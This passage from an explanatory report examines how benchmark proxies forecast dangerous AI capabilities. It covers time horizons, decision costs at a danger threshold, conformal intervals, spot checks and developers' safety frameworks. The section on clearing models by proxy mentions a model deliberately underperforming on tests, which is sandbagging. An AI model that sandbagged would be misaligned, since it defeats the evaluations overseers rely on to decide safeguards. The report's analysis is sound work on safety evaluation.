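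| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. It grew more slowly because success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

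In real work, agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with task length. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because of missing information or broken tools. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones. If 20% are impossible, it must complete every possible one. Naam's correction is meant to account for such failures, but a small error in it has a large effect on an 80% horizon and a much smaller one on a 50% horizon.

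Naam's main point still holds despite these objections. An index-based horizon does not estimate how long a real research task one can safely hand to an agent, and none of the regressions behind it used data on such tasks. The objections are stronger against his comparison of growth rates. On the more stable 50% measure, the gap between real work and benchmarks is growing slowly, and four success rates from one company cannot show whether it will keep growing.

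### Acceleration as a target

Developers and governments may care more about whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole than about single tasks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the change by October 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

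OpenAI's best AI models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, about 17% more than Epoch AI's figure for the field. The two figures cover different periods and use different indices, so they do not show that one company is accelerating more than another.

This evidence cannot test whether an index predicts acceleration, because acceleration is measured with the same index. An AI model that made Anthropic's researchers better at raising benchmark scores would raise both the index and the measured acceleration. Independent evidence would have to come from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

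### How many AI models have both kinds of score

The number of AI models with both proxy scores and a direct measurement limits every selection rule. Suppose that two estimators are equally good, so that each has an even chance of being closer to the truth on any AI model. The chance that one of them wins on all $n$ AI models is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

This is the lowest p-value that counting wins can produce, even when the results could not be more one-sided.

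| Direct measurement | AI models with separate results | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' work in a real laboratory | None; one result for a pool of AI models | – |
| Uplift on one biology task on paper | 3 | 0.25 |
| Help for human hackers | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on the simulated company network | 8 | 0.008 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 6 | 0.03 |
| Epoch AI's own work | 6, all below the standard | – |
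| OpenAI's research tasks | None; results by month | – |

METR's checkable tasks have far more data, with 26 AI models in the analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, though METR skips some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them all. For uplift in biology, testing two more AI models on the same task would lower the smallest possible p-value only to 0.06. Getting below 0.05 would require six models in total, with the same estimator closer on all six.

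## Choosing an estimator for a safety decision

A developer that has measured a capability in only a few AI models still has to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but in a safety decision an underestimate can do far more harm, so the estimator with the lowest average squared error may not lead to the best decisions.

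### A forecast of 40 and a danger threshold of 50

Suppose an estimator forecasts a target score of 40 for a new AI model, and the developer considers any AI model above 50 dangerous. Missing a dangerous AI model costs 20 units, and putting safeguards on a harmless one costs 1. If $p$ is the chance that the true score is above 50, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20p$ and acting has an expected cost of $1-p$. Acting is cheaper when

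$$20p > 1 - p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

To calculate $p$, the developer also needs to know how large the forecast's errors tend to be, and different held-out tests produce different estimates. The table assumes normally distributed errors with mean zero.

| Source of the error figure | Typical error | Chance of a score above 50 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
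| Cross-validation on random splits | 4 | 0.6% | Do nothing |
| Backtest on later AI models | 8 | 10.6% | Add safeguards |

The forecast is the same in both rows, but the decision changes once the typical error exceeds about 6 points. The developer should act on any forecast above 43.3 if the typical error is 4 points, and on any forecast above 36.7 if it is 8.

The figure of 20 is invented, and real cost ratios are hard to find. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the harm step by step. Experts judge how a benchmark score changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage, and a simulation combines these judgments. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harms to check such estimates. In this example, however, a rough ratio is enough. With an error of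 8, safeguards are the better choice at any ratio above 8.5, and with an error of 4, only at ratios above 160. Any ratio between 8.5 and 160 therefore leads to the same two decisions as a ratio of 20.

The choice of test matters more here than the number of AI models used to estimate the error. If the error of 4 was estimated from only ten AI models, allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance of crossing the threshold from 0.6% to 1.6%, which is still too low to justify safeguards.

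### Scoring estimators by their decisions

Instead of ranking estimators by squared error, an analyst can rank them by what their decisions would have cost.

1. Run a backtest in which each estimator predicts later AI models from earlier ones.
2. Turn each estimate into a decision to act or not.
3. Charge 20 for each missed danger and 1 for each false alarm, and pick the estimator with the lowest total.

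Suppose four held-out AI models truly score 20, 30, 45 and 60. Estimator P predicts 20, 30, 45 and 48, and estimator Q predicts 28, 38, 53 and 64. P has the lower RMSE, 6.0 against 7.2. But if the developer acts on estimates above 50, P misses the dangerous AI model, for a loss of 20, while Q raises one false alarm, for a loss of 1. The developer could also keep P and act on estimates above 47, and all four decisions would be correct. The analyst is therefore choosing a safety margin as well as an estimator, and a fair test of that margin requires data that were not used to set it.

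This score assumes that some held-out AI models lie above the threshold. If none has crossed it yet, an estimator that never gives a warning has a perfect score. The analyst can avoid this by asking each estimator for a cautious upper estimate $q$ and charging for every point of error:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 20\,(t - q) & \text{if } t > q \\ q - t & \text{if } t \le q \end{cases}$$

Raising the upper estimate $q$ by a point adds 1 to the loss when the true value $t$ is below $q$ and subtracts 20 when $t$ is above it. The expected loss is lowest when the chance that $t$ exceeds $q$ is 1/21, so acting whenever $q$ is above 50 follows the same rule as before. Estimators can be compared on this loss even if no AI model has crossed the threshold. But only about one model in 21 should exceed its upper estimate, so with a dozen models, the ranking of estimators may depend on a single model.

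The analyst can also divide the held-out AI models into groups by developer, type of training or strength, and pick the estimator whose largest group error is smallest. If the new AI model comes from some mixture of these groups, the estimator's expected squared error on it cannot exceed its expected squared error on the worst group. In the comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, an analyst using this rule would choose AIPW over the ridge regression that ranked first on the random split.

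The guarantee does not cover a new kind of AI model, such as the first reasoning models when they appeared. In small groups, one unusual AI model can determine the result, but an overall average can hide very large differences. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress's error varied about 40-fold between AI models. The error was lower for reasoning models and for higher-scoring ones, but this offers only limited reassurance about frontier AI models, because the test hid some scores while leaving others from the same AI model and its peers visible.

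### Averaging, stacking and disagreement

An analyst who cannot separate the leading estimators can average their estimates. With $K$ estimators $f_k$ and average $\bar f$,

$$(t - \bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (t - f_k)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average is therefore lower than the estimators' mean squared error by exactly the variance of the estimates. The five estimates for $x = 8$ in the earlier extrapolation example average 69.4, and averaging them removes about 150 from the mean squared error whatever the true value is. The average can still be less accurate than the best estimator. If the true value is 80, the average is off by 10.6 points and the straight line by only 2. Averaging also doesn't help when all the estimators are wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

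Stacking learns the weights from data:

1. Collect every estimator's held-out prediction for every old AI model.
2. Find the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the combined predictions closest to the known targets.
3. Refit each estimator on all the data and combine the new estimates with those weights.

Stacking assumes that the estimators that did best on the held-out AI models will also do best on the new one. If the split was random and the new AI model is much stronger, stacking has the same weakness as choosing the single best estimator. In the five-point example, stacking the line and the quadratic gives the line all the weight, which is the same as choosing the line. With so few AI models, equal weights may be safer than fitted ones.

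Averaging the forecasts can also understate the chance of crossing a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, four estimators forecast 35, and a fifth forecasts 60. The average is 40, and with a typical error of 4, the chance of crossing appears to be 0.6%. But if each estimator has a one-in-five chance of being the right one, the chance of crossing is about 20%. The analyst should calculate the chance of crossing under each estimator and average those probabilities. Even a 5% chance that the fifth estimator is right would justify safeguards if missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily.

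Disagreement between estimators can also serve as a warning. The analyst collects estimators with similar held-out error, checks that wide disagreement goes with large errors on old AI models, and measures the target capability directly when the estimates for a new AI model are unusually far apart. This fails when the estimators share a mistake. For example, BenchPress measures disagreement partly by comparing its prediction with those of twelve other methods. Nine are also low-rank methods and the other three are nearest-neighbour methods, so they could easily agree on a wrong estimate for an AI model with an unfamiliar mix of strengths.

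### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds an interval from the ranking of past errors, without assuming a bell curve.

1. Fit the estimator to some of the old AI models.
2. Predict $n$ others and sort the absolute errors.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Add this error to the new estimate and subtract it to get the two ends.

The method requires exchangeability, which means that the new AI model's error is equally likely to have any rank when sorted with the $n$ old errors. If this holds, the true value falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, even with a poor estimator, although the intervals will then be wide.

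For the threshold decision, the same reasoning gives an upper limit equal to the new forecast plus the largest underestimate among $n$ held-out AI models. The chance that the true value exceeds this limit is at most $1/(n+1)$. Lowering that bound to the example's 1/21 takes 20 held-out models. With three, the most for any single biology task in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the method can guarantee only that the chance is at most 25%.

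Exchangeability is doubtful in case (b), where the new AI model is newer and usually stronger than every model in the ranking. Using backtest errors helps if each generation is about as hard to predict from its predecessors as the last one was. The coverage guarantee is also an average over AI models. If intervals contain the true value 95% of the time for 90% of AI models, but only 45% of the time for the frontier 10%, overall coverage is still 90%.

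### BenchPress's trust scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a conformal method whose intervals are wider for riskier predictions. They train a small neural network to output a risk score $r$, which predicts the size of BenchPress's error in each cell. Eight of the network's 16 inputs measure disagreement among prediction methods. The other eight measure how well the score matrix supports the prediction, for example how many scores the AI model has and how closely its nearest peer resembles it. To get a 90% interval, they divide each past error by its risk score, find the 90th percentile of these ratios and multiply it by the new cell's $r$.

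They also turn $r$ into a trust probability, the chance that the true score is within a chosen number of points of the prediction. To estimate it, they group held-out cells by risk, count how many predictions in each group were that close, and constrain the probability so that it never rises as risk rises.

The risk scores identify more accurate predictions. The median error is 4.6 points over all cells, 3.1 for the most trusted 60%, and 1.8 for the most trusted 20%. But the 90% intervals are still about 27 points wide. An interval centered on a forecast of 40 would run from 26.5 to 53.5 and so not rule out a score above 50.

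The widths also cast doubt on the threshold example's assumption that errors are normally distributed. With normal errors, a 95% interval is 19% wider than a 90% one. BenchPress's 95% interval is 31% wider than its 90% interval, so very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. A calculated chance as low as 0.6% is therefore not very reliable.

A separate experiment measured the coverage of 80% intervals on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. As the number of revealed scores per benchmark rose from 5 to 20, the median interval width shrank from 32 to 23 points, while coverage of the hidden scores stayed between 79.8% and 80.0%. This is good evidence for case (a), but it is not evidence that coverage would be the same for a stronger release, because the hidden scores belonged to AI models already in the matrix.

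### Spot checks

All these remedies reuse old data, whereas a spot check measures the target on a few more AI models. As in the earlier example with textbook and hands-on scores, the most useful AI models for separating two estimators are those on which they disagree most. A spot check can go as follows:

1. List the AI models that testers could still put through the target test, including the new one if possible.
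2. Run every shortlisted estimator and rank the AI models by the spread of the estimates.
3. Measure the most disputed AI models, plus a few of the others at random.
4. Drop estimators that the results contradict, and correct the bias of the rest.

For step 4, the analyst can adapt a method by Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*. They estimate an AI model's average score on $N$ prompts after running only $n$ of them. Matrix completion predicts the score $\hat y_j$ on every prompt from other AI models' results, and the true scores $s_j$ on the prompts in the measured set $J$ correct the predictions:

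$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in J}(s_j - \hat y_j)$$

This resembles the AIPW correction. Fisch and colleagues predict each measured prompt's score from a fit that excluded that score, so that overfitting doesn't bias the second term. They also scale the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, so that useless predictions get almost no weight and the estimate stays close to the plain average of the measured scores.

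On five text benchmarks, the resulting confidence intervals were over 20% narrower on average when few prompts had scores, and over 30% narrower on one. Scoring about 45% of the prompts gave the precision that would otherwise require scoring 60%. Filling in the missing scores with predictions but without the correction gave invalid intervals and sometimes larger errors than ignoring the predictions.

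The formula assumes that the choice of prompts has nothing to do with their content, as in a random draw. Choosing by disagreement breaks that assumption. Suppose an estimator is accurate on eight AI models and 10 points too low on two disputed ones, so that on average it is 2 points too low. Measuring only the disputed two would suggest adding 10 points to every forecast. The remedy is to give every AI model a known chance $\pi_i$ of selection and weight the results accordingly:

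$$\text{correction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in J}\frac{s_i - \hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

If the analyst measures both disputed AI models ($\pi_i = 1$) and two of the other eight chosen at random ($\pi_i = 1/4$), the correction is $(10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/10 = 2$, which is correct. Measuring the random two can also catch mistakes that all the estimators share, which don't show up as disagreement.

Even if the average is correct, the forecast for a single AI model can be wrong. If the new AI model is disputed, adding the 10 points found on similar AI models makes more sense than adding 2, and would raise a forecast of 40 to the threshold of 50. But the 10-point figure relies on only two measurements. The intervals of Fisch and colleagues are valid for large samples, and four AI models are far too few.

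### When the target is a human trial

A human trial makes the correction much noisier. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the difference between the two groups' completion rates has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, so any correction based on it is at least that uncertain. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,100 people per group. Many earlier studies were far smaller, including trials in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues with 8 and 10 participants per group. If nobody in a group of eight completes a task, the true completion rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

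Individual results are also harder to predict. CollabEval saves effort because many AI models can answer the same prompt, so their scores show how hard it is. But a participant who has worked with one AI model brings what they learned to the next, so each can be a novice only once. Trial designers can reduce noise by testing participants' skills beforehand, or use fewer participants by comparing several AI models with one control group.

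Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for 95% power at the 5% significance level, which leaves a 5% chance of missing the smallest effect that would be worrying. This is a clear improvement on the more common 80% power, but it only makes the two error rates equal. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it might be worth accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who claim safety to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance, because a non-significant result in a small trial is weak evidence of safety.

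### A trigger for testing or grounds for clearance

One view is that proxies should be used only to trigger direct tests. Vaccaro and colleagues come close to this view. They would use regressions to track new versions and save human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a threshold. The argument is strongest when the direct test is cheap. If a conclusive test costs a tenth as much as unnecessary safeguards, testing in the opening example beats doing nothing whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%. The developer should therefore run the test at a typical error of either 4 or 8. Fewer tests would be justified if the test were a slow trial that held up a release.

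The opposing view is that low proxy scores can be enough to declare an AI model safe. Developers release new versions too often to run a full trial on each, and many AI models are clearly weak. If an AI model cannot answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure, it probably cannot guide a novice through it. This is the most persuasive argument for clearing an AI model this way, because it relies on a missing prerequisite and needs no precise regression. The argument fails if testers did not bring out the AI model's full ability, if it deliberately underperformed, or if the supposed prerequisite is unnecessary.

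The two views are closer in practice than they sound, because an AI model that never triggers a test is released as if someone had cleared it. Both depend on how often a dangerous AI model gets a low estimate. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 5% of the time, an analyst would need to check the estimator on 59 independent dangerous AI models and find no misses. No such dataset exists for the targets discussed here, so a developer who clears AI models on proxies alone should keep a wide margin below the threshold. Developers should also spot-check some AI models with low estimates, because testing only those with high estimates would never reveal a miss.

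### What developers' frameworks do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explained in April 2025 that OpenAI had so far been confident its AI models were safe to deploy because their abilities were limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats automated tests as proxies that can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Experts and more expensive tests supply further evidence. OpenAI adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

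OpenAI faced such a case in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming AI model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary, but cited it as a reason for more urgent work on safeguards. This fits the threshold example, in which a modest chance of danger is enough reason to act. The evidence included tests of Astra itself, so the case does not show whether a regression on older AI models would have given the same warning.

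Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier AI model, except for some low-risk releases. For later versions, Google first looks at general benchmarks and other characteristics to see whether capabilities have materially increased. It may then use automated benchmarks to confirm that the AI model remains below a dangerous level, which is a form of clearance by proxy. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels and may adjust them if progress speeds up. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly has one stage for monitoring leading indicators and another for deeper assessment.

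Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify in advance which tests decide whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. It requires a new risk analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that the company judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. One of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research applies if progress in overall capabilities becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible main cause. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal index had sped up by a factor of 1.9. If this estimate and the threshold use comparable baselines, a standard error of only 0.2 would leave a 31% chance that the true factor is above 2.

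The frameworks are much less specific about what chance of error is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores predate the 2026 versions and rate written commitments, which may differ from what developers do. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast of 40 with an error of 8 should count as safe.

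### What to report with an estimate

A reader who has to act on an estimate needs five things besides the number itself:

- **Split:** which AI models or scores the analyst held out, and how closely that imitates the new case.
- **Candidates:** every estimator and setting the analyst tried, including those that lost.
- **Error by split:** the errors from random splits and from the backtest side by side, with the number of independent AI models behind each.
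- **Distance:** how far the new AI model's proxy scores lie beyond those of the measured AI models, and whether any of them has a similar mix of strengths.
- **Spread:** the estimates from all the candidates that the held-out tests could not separate.
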